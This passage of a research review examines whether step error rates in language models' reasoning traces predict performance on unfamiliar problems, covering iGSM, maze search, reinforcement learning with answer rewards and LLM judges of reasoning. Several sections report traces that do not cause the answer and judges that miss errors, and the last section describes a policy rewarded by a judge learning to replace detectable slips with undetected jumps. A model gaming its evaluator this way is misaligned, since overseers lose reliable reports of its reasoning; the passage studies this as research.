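| 15 | | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 98.4% | 83.3% | 80.2% | 7.5% |
| 22 | 98.2% | 67.8% | 56.7% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 98.2% | 58.0% | 42.4% | 31.6% |

To produce an accuracy of 58.0%, a constant error rate would have to be 2.3% per operation, almost 30 times the rate on familiar problems. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the margin of error on the 98.8% is about 0.3 points, which keeps the forecast above 97%.

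Checking the steps of the 15-operation traces would not have improved the forecast. The number of valid traces happened to equal the number of right answers (4,047 of 4,096), so the steps and the answers imply the same error rate. A researcher who looked at shorter problems separately would have found no wrong answers up to 13 operations and a few at 14 and 15. The researcher might have suspected trouble near the edge of the training range, but could not have told how quickly errors would increase.

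The validity of a trace was much more informative about whether its own answer was right. On 23-operation problems, 94% of valid traces had the right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. But to use this, a researcher would have to check traces on the unfamiliar problems themselves, and could then just check the answers.

### How wrong steps led to right answers

Of the 2,376 right answers to 23-operation problems, 750 had invalid traces, none because of an arithmetic error. Of those 750 traces, 352 did not parse, for example because they used a capital U after defining only a lowercase u. A human reader might forgive that as a typing error. Not counting these 352 as errors lowers the trace error rate from 31.6% to about 17%, though some of them may contain other mistakes.

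The next largest group, 377 traces, had a step that used the wrong inputs. The right answer survived in one of four ways:

- In 234 traces, the wrong quantity or result happened to have the right value.
- In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, the wrong value affected later steps but the answer still came out right.
- In 4, nothing used the wrong value again.

In one problem, the model must find how many cells the Gobi Desert has, counting those in the organs of its gorillas and cheetahs. The model multiplies by the number of cells in the wrong organ, but the other factor is zero, so the product is zero either way. Wrong steps often produce the right value in iGSM, because there are only 23 possible values and any product with a zero factor is zero. A model that always answered zero would get about 15% right. Wrong steps probably lead to right answers less often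 in ordinary word problems, so the 31.6% should not be taken as an estimate for them.

The lack of arithmetic errors fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that longer problems mainly increase a few kinds of error. Adding two numbers is no harder at step 20 than at step 5, but there are more earlier quantities to confuse. If most familiar problems are too short for this confusion to occur, the error rate on them mainly measures skills that do not decline on longer problems.

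### Did the model learn to reason?

Ye and colleagues studied the same kind of model and came to a more optimistic conclusion, that the models learned to reason instead of memorising templates. As Puduppully and colleagues describe the argument, the models stay accurate on problems longer than any in training, write solutions with no unnecessary steps, and hold information in their internal states that suggests planning.

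Ye and colleagues count a problem as solved only if both the answer and the trace are right. By that standard, their model solved 76.8% of 23-operation problems. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with the same recipe, but it solved only 39.7%, or 41.3% after training for twice as long. The reason for the difference is unclear. Even 76.8% is far below the 98.6% one would forecast from Ye and colleagues' 99.1% at 15 operations, assuming a constant error rate per operation.

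Results also varied between runs. Puduppully and colleagues trained a second model the same way, and its accuracy was slightly higher at 15 operations (99.1%, against 98.8%) but much lower at 23 (47.3%, against 58.0%). Two models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar problems can therefore differ considerably on unfamiliar ones.

Most of the new evidence concerns the lack of unnecessary steps. The correct traces in iGSM's training data contain none, so a model might just be copying their style. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training a model on traces that compute every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of this model's traces had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

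They also changed which quantity the question was about. In training, it is always the one at the end of the dependency graph, so a model could look selective just by working towards the end. In 20-operation problems, the change raised the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant facts, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the unnecessary steps led towards the quantity in the original question.

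Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the model's choice of steps depends on how the questions are posed. But more than 90% of its traces with right answers had no unnecessary steps, although it had never trained on a question of this kind. A model that only worked towards the end of the graph would surely have written many more unnecessary steps. The result therefore seems compatible with a weaker version of Ye and colleagues' claim, and it doesn't address their evidence from the models' internal states.

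The model trained to compute every quantity was less accurate than the original model at 15 operations (86.5%, against 98.8%) but more accurate at 23 (68.7%, against 58.0%). A second run gave similar figures, 90.1% and 67.0%. Perhaps computing everything gave the model practice at writing longer traces, so that 23-operation problems were less unfamiliar. Anyone who chose between these two policies by their accuracy on the longest familiar problems would have chosen the worse one for longer problems.

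### Training on damaged traces

If a trace is useful because its steps are correct, then a model trained on bad traces should do badly. Puduppully and colleagues damaged the training traces in two ways but kept the right answers. In one version, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. In the other, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the remaining sentences intact. The models learned to write the same kinds of traces, so none of their traces passed the check.

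| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None (answer only) | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

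The model trained on other problems' traces solved 82% of familiar problems, even though its working is always irrelevant to the problem. In one case, the question is how many bones a shark has. The trace is about canned peas and chicken wings and ends with the value 0, but the model gives the correct answer of 11.

Over half of the familiar test problems have five operations or fewer, and the model evidently solves those without using the trace. Its accuracy falls to 37% on problems with ten operations and 20% on those with 15. Beyond the training range, it scores 16% to 17%, close to the 15% it would get by always answering zero. A model trained to give only the answer does slightly better on familiar problems, so writing an irrelevant trace doesn't help.

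Shuffling the first 10% of sentences had no such effect. The model trained on those shuffled traces did as well as the one trained on correct traces, even on 23-operation problems, where the two-point difference is well within the variation between runs. The two models generalise equally well even though the checker finds errors in 100% of the first model's traces on 15-operation problems and in only 0.5% of the second's.

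The shuffling removed very little, so the experiment doesn't show that the correctness of a trace is unimportant. A correct trace always begins with a quantity that depends on no other computed quantity. In the manatee problem, the first sentence copies the number 18 from the question, and a model can look up such a value again. The later sentences, which contain most of the computation, were intact in the training data.

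The shuffled part can also contain usable results. In one example from the model trained with 30% shuffling, the trace begins with a jumble of words, letters and numbers. The first readable step uses the value 13, which appears in the jumble and is the correct result of several earlier calculations. In another example, the model takes 5 from the jumble where it needed 19. The arithmetic in every later step is correct, but the answer is wrong. The model seems to use the numbers in the jumble even though the checker can't parse them.

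Accuracy on longer problems falls steeply as more of the trace is shuffled, dropping to 27.8% at 23 operations with 30% shuffled. The experiment shows that good generalisation does not require a valid trace, and that an all-or-nothing check can miss useful computation. Scoring the readable steps separately might have put the model trained with 10% shuffling close to the one trained on correct traces, but Puduppully and colleagues do not report such scores.

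### Search records in mazes

Mazes give a different result. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They used the architecture of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but reduced its vocabulary, which left about 380 million parameters.

The training traces were records of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of open cells, which it has found but not yet explored. For each cell it calculates a total: the number of moves from the start plus an estimate of the distance left to the goal. It picks the open cell with the lowest total, closes it, adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it closes the goal. Each line of the trace records one cell that the algorithm opened or closed, with both numbers.

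The checker replays the trace and rejects it if it enters a wall, opens a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or never reaches the goal. It also rejects the trace if the resulting path differs from the model's answer. It doesn't require the shortest path.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on loop-free mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm and another on cave-like grids with randomly placed walls, using 500,000 problems for each. They tested both on 1,000 mazes from each of five generators, and also trained versions of both on traces from unrelated mazes. The table gives the share of mazes solved and, for models trained on correct traces, the trace error rate in brackets.

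| Test mazes | Wilson-trained, correct traces | Wilson-trained, unrelated traces | Cave-trained, correct traces | Cave-trained, unrelated traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% (2.3%) | 83.3% | 40.8% (11.0%) | 45.8% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 83.2% (2.8%) | 85.0% | 44.6% (7.0%) | 51.0% |
| Depth-first (no loops) | 54.0% (8.0%) | 52.6% | 19.9% (14.6%) | 29.0% |
| Drunkard's walk (caves) | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% (14.8%) | 95.4% |
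| Random walls (caves) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% (18.9%) | 89.1% |

When the two models trained on correct traces were each tested on the kind of maze they had trained on, the Wilson-trained model was more accurate and had a much lower trace error rate (2.3%, against 18.9%). But it solved no caves, while the cave-trained model solved 41% of the Wilson mazes, so the model that made more wrong steps on familiar problems did better on unfamiliar ones. This compares only two models, and they trained on different mazes, so the variety of the caves may explain the result.

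Training on unrelated traces, taken from other mazes, did surprisingly little harm. A model trained only on answers solved 10.0% of Wilson mazes, and adding unrelated traces raised that to 83.3%. Of the models trained on cave mazes, the one given unrelated traces beat the one given correct traces on every kind of maze, and a second pair of training runs gave the same ranking.

On longer searches, the results look more like those from iGSM. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes of that kind, and 12.1% of its right answers had an invalid trace. It solved 16.2% of mazes whose correct traces had 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 48.2% of its right answers there had an invalid trace.

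### More right answers and more wrong steps

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models on 10,000 more mazes with reinforcement learning. In the model first trained on cave mazes with correct traces, accuracy and the trace error rate both rose on every kind of maze.

| Test mazes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trace error rate before | Trace error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8% | 63.7% | 11.0% | 47.9% |
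| Kruskal | 44.6% | 68.8% | 7.0% | 50.1% |
| Depth-first | 19.9% | 27.9% | 14.6% | 49.5% |
| Drunkard's walk | 62.1% | 91.2% | 14.8% | 54.3% |
| Random walls | 56.2% | 89.1% | 18.9% | 56.6% |

On its familiar random-wall mazes, the model originally solved 46% of problems with a valid trace and 11% with an invalid one. Afterwards it solved 39% with a valid trace and 50% with an invalid one, so the whole improvement came from solutions with invalid traces. A developer who stopped training because they took the rising trace error rate as a sign of worse generalisation would have missed large gains on unfamiliar mazes.

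By contrast, the Wilson-trained model's trace error rate fell slightly during training, from 2.9% (2.3% in another of the paper's tables) to 1.8%. Its accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, but it still solved no caves. Across the two models, then, whether the trace error rate rose or fell during training did not predict performance under shift.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained three models on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with unrelated traces for a quarter, half or three quarters of the mazes. After reinforcement learning, the models' trace error rates on Wilson mazes were 8%, 26% and 87%. They solved 52%, 65% and 64% of the unfamiliar depth-first mazes, so the model with the lowest trace error rate solved the fewest.

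In all these figures, a trace is invalid if it contains even one faulty operation. A trace of 2,500 tokens records about 500 operations, so an error rate of only 0.17% per operation would invalidate 57% of such traces. A model with a high trace error rate here may therefore still carry out nearly every operation correctly. Models trained on unrelated traces are an exception, because they usually make an error immediately.

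### Why unrelated traces helped in mazes but not in iGSM

Puduppully and colleagues suggest an explanation. The unfamiliar mazes have a different structure but the same grid size, while the harder iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem needs more sequential calculations than that allows, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back, but an unrelated trace contains none.

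On this view, unrelated tokens can still help with work that doesn't have to be done in sequence, because they give the model more computation before it answers. Puduppully and colleagues cite an experiment in which models wrote filler tokens instead of reasoning. The filler worked nearly as well as reasoning on a task that splits into independent parts, but it didn't seem to replace reasoning that has to be done in sequence.

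The form of the answer may matter too. An iGSM answer is a single number, so a model without a useful trace has to produce it all at once, whereas a maze path is a long list of moves, and the model can do some of the computation while writing it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Wilson-trained model that wrote only the path solved just 10% of mazes.

Nobody has tested these conjectures directly. Valmeekam and colleagues tested longer searches only on a model trained on correct traces. If the first explanation is right, a model trained on unrelated traces should lose its advantage when mazes require longer searches.

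The advantage may also be limited to models trained from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English. It solved 99.3% of depth-first mazes with correct traces, 76.6% with unrelated traces and 78.2% with no traces. It also did better with correct traces than with unrelated ones on both kinds of cave. The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the others, but the results on transfer are the opposite.

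Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on this line of work to argue that calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" gives users false confidence, since a trace can improve the answer without logically leading to it. Their argument is only about what a user can learn from reading the tokens, and they do not dispute that the tokens help the model. The iGSM and maze studies share several authors with this paper, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement from separate groups would be.

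### Right and wrong traces in question answering

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, some of the same researchers (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) fine-tuned two small models to answer questions from a passage of ordinary text. Each trace had two steps that a program could check: naming the type of question and quoting the relevant fact. One version of each model trained on correct traces, another on traces with the wrong question type and the wrong fact, and a third on answers alone. All three trained on the right answers.

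| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Incorrect traces led to better answers in three of the six comparisons and worse answers in the other three. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, tested only on CoTemp QA, correct traces led to better answers (82.0% against 79.3%).

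Bhambri and colleagues conclude that there is little correlation between correct traces and correct answers, partly because a statistical test found no significant association between them. They take this result as proof that the two are independent, but such a test can miss a real association, and they ran it only on models trained on incorrect traces. Those models still wrote some correct steps, quoting the right fact in 57% and 74% of cases on CoTemp QA. The main experiments use test questions of the same kinds as the training questions, so they provide little evidence about distribution shift.

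### Steps that restate the problem

How much each step contains may matter more than whether every step is right. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve equations such as

$$-4(2x+13)+10=-122$$

Every trace listed the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". The versions differed in how often the trace also included the resulting equation, in this example −4(2x + 13) = −132. One version included it after every operation, others after every second operation, every third, and so on, and the last version never included it.

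The model that restated the equation after every operation solved 97.3% of the test problems. The one that never restated it solved 58.7%, barely more than a model trained to answer without showing any steps (56.4%). The first model did almost as well when trained on half as many problems, which equalized the amount of training text, so extra text doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers also checked whether the listed operations led to the answer. Without restated equations, 16.6% of the right answers came with wrong working, but this almost never happened when an equation followed every operation.

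The model with fewer wrong steps also lost less accuracy as problems got longer. Its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 12 operations, the maximum in training, and fell substantially only beyond that. Accuracy fell quickly with length for models that restated the equation less often. This is the best evidence in these studies that fewer wrong steps go with better performance on unfamiliar problems, though the format of the trace probably caused both.

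Nadgir and colleagues offer a theory of why the format matters. If the latest equation contains everything needed for the next step, the model only has to learn how to get from one short piece of text to the next. Short problems can teach it all the transitions that long problems require. Suppose there are $|E|$ possible transitions, and training traces are a random sample of all the possible ones. The expected number of samples needed to cover every transition in a share $1-\epsilon$ of all traces is then at most

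$$\frac{|E|}{\epsilon}$$

With 1,000 transitions and $\epsilon$ = 5%, the number of samples is 20,000, even if the transitions can combine into billions of traces. In tests on artificial sequences, models learned over 95% of the possible traces after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them.

This may also help explain why the iGSM model did so badly on longer problems despite training on correct traces. Each iGSM step states one new value, not everything needed to continue, so a later step may need a value from anywhere in the trace and a fact from anywhere in the problem. Longer problems contain more of both. Nadgir and colleagues did not test iGSM, so this is an untested possibility, but it is consistent with the many steps that used the wrong inputs.

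The model that restated every equation did worse in another test, where Nadgir and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, and the model can undo it by subtracting 5. When each operation had a 20% chance of being replaced, the model that restated every equation got 333 answers right, and the one that never did got 473. A random operation had actually occurred in only about 88 of the 333, compared with about 309 of the 473.

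Restating the equation often seems to make mistakes rarer but harder to repair. When the model wrote a wrong equation, it usually continued from it, because it had learned to rely on the latest one. Models that restated the equation less often drew on more of the earlier text, so they were more likely to recover. The policy with the lowest step error rate was therefore the most robust to longer problems but the least robust to disturbances in its own working.

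## What reinforcement learning does to answers and steps

Developers widely train reasoning policies by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of traces for one problem, and each trace earns a reward $R$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes each trace's advantage,

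$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every token more likely in a trace with a positive advantage and less likely in a trace with a negative one.

Suppose a policy writes eight traces for the face-mask problem and four of them reach the correct answer, 12. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so those four traces get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If one of the correct traces includes the statement that there are two days in a day, it still gets +1, and training makes that statement more likely. A trace with correct reasoning and a miscopied final number gets −1 throughout, including on its correct steps.

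### Why the steps may improve anyway

Wen and colleagues argue that this training still favours sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Let $p$ be the share of traces with sound reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that a flawed one does. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{flawed: }\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

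If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the first average is positive and the second is negative, so sound reasoning becomes more common. With $p$ = 30%, $\alpha$ = 90% and $\beta$ = 20%, the averages are +1.0 and −0.43.

But the average for flawed traces combines those with right answers and those with wrong ones. Out of 100 traces, 14 are flawed but reach the right answer, and each gets an advantage of +1.2, the same as the 27 sound traces with right answers. If training eliminated the traces with wrong answers and left the others in proportion, the share of sound traces would rise from 30% to 66%, but the trace error rate would stay at 34% (14 out of 41). Every trace would then earn the same reward, so all advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing more from that problem.

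The trace error rate falls only if what the policy learns on one problem changes how it solves others. Multiplying all the numbers in a question works on the problem about Tyrion's masks but fails on most word problems, so training on varied problems should discourage it. Training does little to discourage a shortcut that works on nearly all the training problems.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ may not always exceed $\beta$, in which case training could reinforce bad reasoning. The word-matching shortcut that McCoy and colleagues studied gave the right verdict in 89% of the relevant training cases. A policy whose attempts at real reasoning succeeded only 80% of the time would move towards such a shortcut and then do badly on problems where the shortcut fails.

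### The evidence from CoT-Pass@K

Wen and colleagues were responding to a finding by Yue and colleagues about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K traces has the right answer. When K is large enough, a base model (one without reinforcement learning) overtakes its trained version on this measure. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training only makes the model more likely to use good solutions it already had.

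Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's right answers came from bad reasoning. They compared that model, Qwen2.5-32B, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on answers, and had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge the reasoning. On Pass@K, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions for every K up to 1,024. The base model can't have memorised the 2025 problems, because they came out after its training data ended.

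The researchers also repeated the training themselves and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start, on both easy and hard training questions. After about 180 training steps, the policy answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. One would expect this if the policy stops learning from a problem once all its answers are right.

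The AIME problems were new to the policy but similar in kind to its training problems. Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, was the closest to a distribution shift. The trained model showed no improvement there, even though its reasoning in competition mathematics was judged better. Wen and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the mismatch between Minerva and the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

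### What the judge missed

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether the judge notices bad reasoning. They took 720 solutions with right answers, written by two recent Qwen models, and used a program to make four damaged copies of each, so they knew exactly what was wrong. The table shows the share of solutions that three judges accepted, including the one that Wen and colleagues used.

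| Edit | Judge used by Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 87% | about 85% | about 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 62% | 25% | 54% |

Changing a number in the working did not affect any judge's verdict. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually rejected a wrong final answer, but did so less often when the same wrong number ran through the whole trace, although that damages more of the reasoning. The judge from the original study accepted most wrong answers.

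The edits are milder than many natural errors. One altered number in a long trace may not affect the argument, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used it. The judges also reject some traces with correct answers. Qwen3.6 approved 61.6% of such traces from the older Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% from newer models. So the gap that Wen and colleagues found on AIME probably reflects a real difference between the two models' traces, but nobody has shown that the steps differ in correctness. The judge may, for instance, prefer working that looks complete.

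Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the judge lowers scores much less for newer models. With 64 attempts per problem, CoT-Pass@K averaged 19.7 points below Pass@K for the older models and 4.1 points below for the newer ones. A model gets credit for a problem under CoT-Pass@K if the judge approves at least one of its right answers, and the newer models typically produce dozens per problem.

Some of the remaining gap arises because a solution counts as not approved when the judge runs out of tokens before giving a verdict. When Gemma 4 judged the Qwen3.5 models' solutions to competition problems, counting unfinished verdicts as approvals reduced the measured gap by up to 93%.

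Other checks of the same training also don't settle the question. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), researchers read a random sample of outputs and found valid reasoning behind most right answers, particularly at larger K. This is evidence against the idea that base models catch up mainly by guessing. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that training on answers made consecutive steps in GSM8K solutions more consistent with one another, according to a language-model judge, but notes that greater consistency does not guarantee a valid solution.

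### Traces that the answer does not need

A trace may also have little to do with how the policy got its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tracked two measures of this during training. For the first, causal importance, a program cuts the trace off after $k$ tokens and makes the policy answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability that the policy then gives to its eventual answer, and $p_T$ is the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens, the score is

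$$\text{causal importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the policy had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the trace is clear enough to lead someone else to an answer. A program removes the stated answer from the trace. GPT-4o-mini then predicts the answer twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. The trace scores 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't.

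Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, rewarding only right answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. On the tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, a policy trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well as one trained to reason, scoring 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the policy trained to reason had an 18-point advantage. Both scores rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

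Neither measure counts wrong steps. A policy can ignore a trace whose steps are all correct, or rely heavily on one that is full of mistakes. In one of the paper's examples of improved reasoning, which involves mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, the trace correctly works out that the top row is 5 8 but then writes it as 5 5 in the result (unless this is a misprint). The findings do limit what a step error rate can predict, because if the policy doesn't use its trace, errors in the trace are little help in predicting how it will handle a new problem.

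On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on examples of reasoning written by the stronger model o3-mini, then on answers. With 512 examples, sufficiency ended at about 0.75, compared with below 0.1 without them, and accuracy ended well above the roughly 30% the model reached without them. Clearer reasoning and better answers therefore rose together on the kinds of task the model had trained on, but the main experiments didn't test unfamiliar tasks.

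### Agreement between traces

If sound reasoning tends to follow similar lines, a right-answer trace that differs from the rest may contain flawed reasoning. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO that wrote 32 traces for each Minerva problem. They measured how closely each right-answer trace matched the other right-answer traces for the same problem in wording and meaning. This gave 126 pairs, each containing the most and least typical right-answer traces for one problem.

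The researchers then labelled the traces without knowing which was which. They called a trace spurious if it contained an unresolved error or did not adequately support its answer. They judged 35% of the least typical traces spurious, compared with 22% of the most typical. The two groups differed most in how many traces were self-contradictory.

Agreement is still an unreliable guide for any single trace. One problem asks for the price of barley in a small country that trades freely at a world price of $1. At that price, the country demands three bushels and supplies one, so it must import two. Both traces give the right price, but the more typical one repeatedly labels the two bushels as exports, while the less typical one correctly labels them as imports. A policy rewarded for agreement could learn a mistake like this if enough of its traces shared it.

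Son and colleagues went on to reward agreement with a method called RoAR, which gives each trace that reaches the right answer a bonus equal to its average similarity to the rest of the group. In a blind check of 100 problems that four policies had all solved, the policy trained with RoAR produced the fewest spurious traces. The other three were trained with plain GRPO; GRPO-CARE, which rewards reasoning that fits the answer; and DRA-GRPO, which gives extra weight to unusual traces.

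| Policy | Spurious traces | Accuracy over five benchmarks, one attempt | Accuracy over five benchmarks, four attempts | Accuracy on Minerva, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoAR | 18% | 55.5% | 68.3% | 30.9% |
| GRPO-CARE | 27% | 50.1% | 65.1% | 29.0% |
| GRPO | 32% | 49.5% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| DRA-GRPO | 37% | 54.0% | 63.7% | 32.4% |

These figures can be used for a crude test of whether sounder traces go with better answers. The spurious rate has a correlation of −0.36 with accuracy on one attempt and −0.88 with accuracy on four attempts, both in the expected direction. On Minerva, which differs most from the training problems, the correlation is 0.11. With only four policies, even the −0.88 could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 0.5. DRA-GRPO's single-attempt scores come mostly from earlier publications, so they may not be directly comparable.

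RoAR's gain in accuracy over GRPO is uncertain too. The 6-point gain in the table comes from one training run, and two other runs with different random seeds gave changes of +0.1 and −0.9 points. On Minerva, the average gain over the three runs was 1.1 points, and only 0.2 points for a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. Son and colleagues do not report spurious rates for each run, so readers cannot check whether the runs with the largest fall in spurious traces also had the largest gain in accuracy.

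### Starting from corrupted traces

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to imitate worked solutions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how much the correctness of those solutions matters. They inserted errors into GSM8K solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried the wrong numbers through the later steps. They produced 361 versions of the training data, including a clean one, by varying the type and position of the error, the share of damaged solutions, and whether the working or the final answer was wrong. They trained a copy of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B on each version, then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

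After imitation training alone, accuracy with two attempts per problem was 43.6% with clean data and an average of 13.8% when every solution was damaged. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to about 60% whatever the share of damaged solutions, and the worst version ended 1.8 points below the clean one.

Incorrect working on a different kind of problem also helped. In another test, Misra and colleagues used eight examples, each a single addition with a wrong sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, the model reached 69.3% with these examples, compared with 60.7% with the clean GSM8K solutions and 35.0% with no examples. They conclude that imitation teaches the form of a solution, while reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. Yu and colleagues did not compare their good examples with bad ones in the same format, so the good examples may have helped partly by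 teaching form.

Misra and colleagues also report that accuracy before reinforcement learning was almost uncorrelated with accuracy afterwards. But nearly all the policies trained on GSM8K solutions ended within two points of one another, so there was little variation to predict.

The title of Misra and colleagues' paper claims that the policy unlearns its corrupted reasoning, but they measured only the accuracy of its answers after reinforcement learning. In the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised accuracy while making more traces invalid, so a recovery in accuracy doesn't show that the steps recovered. Misra and colleagues also tested only on GSM8K problems, so their results don't show whether policies that started from wrong steps would do worse on unfamiliar problems.

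### Rewards designed to improve transfer

Some researchers reward good steps in the hope that the policy will then do better on new problems. Group Causal Counterfactual Policy Optimization, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, is one such method. The policy marks where each stage of its reasoning begins and ends. At the end of each stage, the program takes the policy's internal state, a list of $d$ numbers, adds small random changes to it, and observes how the policy's probabilities for the possible answers respond. The reward for a stage has two parts:

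$$\text{stability}=\text{average of }e^{-\lVert q-q'\rVert^2/\tau},\qquad \text{expressiveness}=\text{average of }\frac{\lVert u'\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

Here $u$ is the internal state, $q$ is the answer probabilities, $u'$ and $q'$ are their values after the random change, and $\tau$ is a constant. The training adds this reward to the usual reward for a right answer, so a good stage can earn a reward even if the answer is wrong.

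Wang and colleagues reason that real understanding should survive small disturbances and a lucky guess should not. But a step can be stable without being true, so one that reliably leads the policy to a wrong answer would also score well.

The second part is meant to penalise steps that carry little information, but the paper's definition of the noise seems to prevent this. The noise has a standard deviation of $c\lVert u\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ in each of the $d$ numbers, where $c$ is a constant, so the average ratio is about $1+c^2$ regardless of the step's content.

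Across six mathematics benchmarks, two 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 3.2 and 3.5 points higher with the method than with GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.2 points higher. On Minerva, the gains were between 2.1 and 3.3 points. If these gains hold up in other training runs, the method improves transfer to at least some less familiar problems.

That would not show that step error rates predicted the improvement. Wang and colleagues illustrate the better reasoning with sample traces, but their main results don't include a step error rate for the trained policies. The method could have helped in other ways, for example by giving more precise feedback within each trace or by making the policy less sensitive to noise. Testing the prediction would require comparing many policies, as outlined earlier.

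### When the step measure becomes the target

Rewarding a model for a low step error rate can lower the measured rate without improving the reasoning. Suppose a judge catches every arithmetic slip but never notices an unjustified jump. If 80 of 1,000 right-answer traces contain a slip and another 20 contain a jump, the measured error rate is 8% and the true rate is 10%. A model rewarded for the judge's approval might learn to skip the calculations it used to get wrong. If 5 traces then contain a slip and another 120 contain a jump, the measured rate falls to 0.5% while the true rate rises to 12.5%.

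Correcting for the judge's known mistakes does not solve this problem. The judge caught 80% of the flawed traces before training but only 4% (5 out of 125) afterwards. A correction based on the 80% figure would put the true rate at about 0.6%. For the same reason, the measured rate could stop predicting success on unfamiliar problems, even if it did predict success among policies that never trained on the measure.

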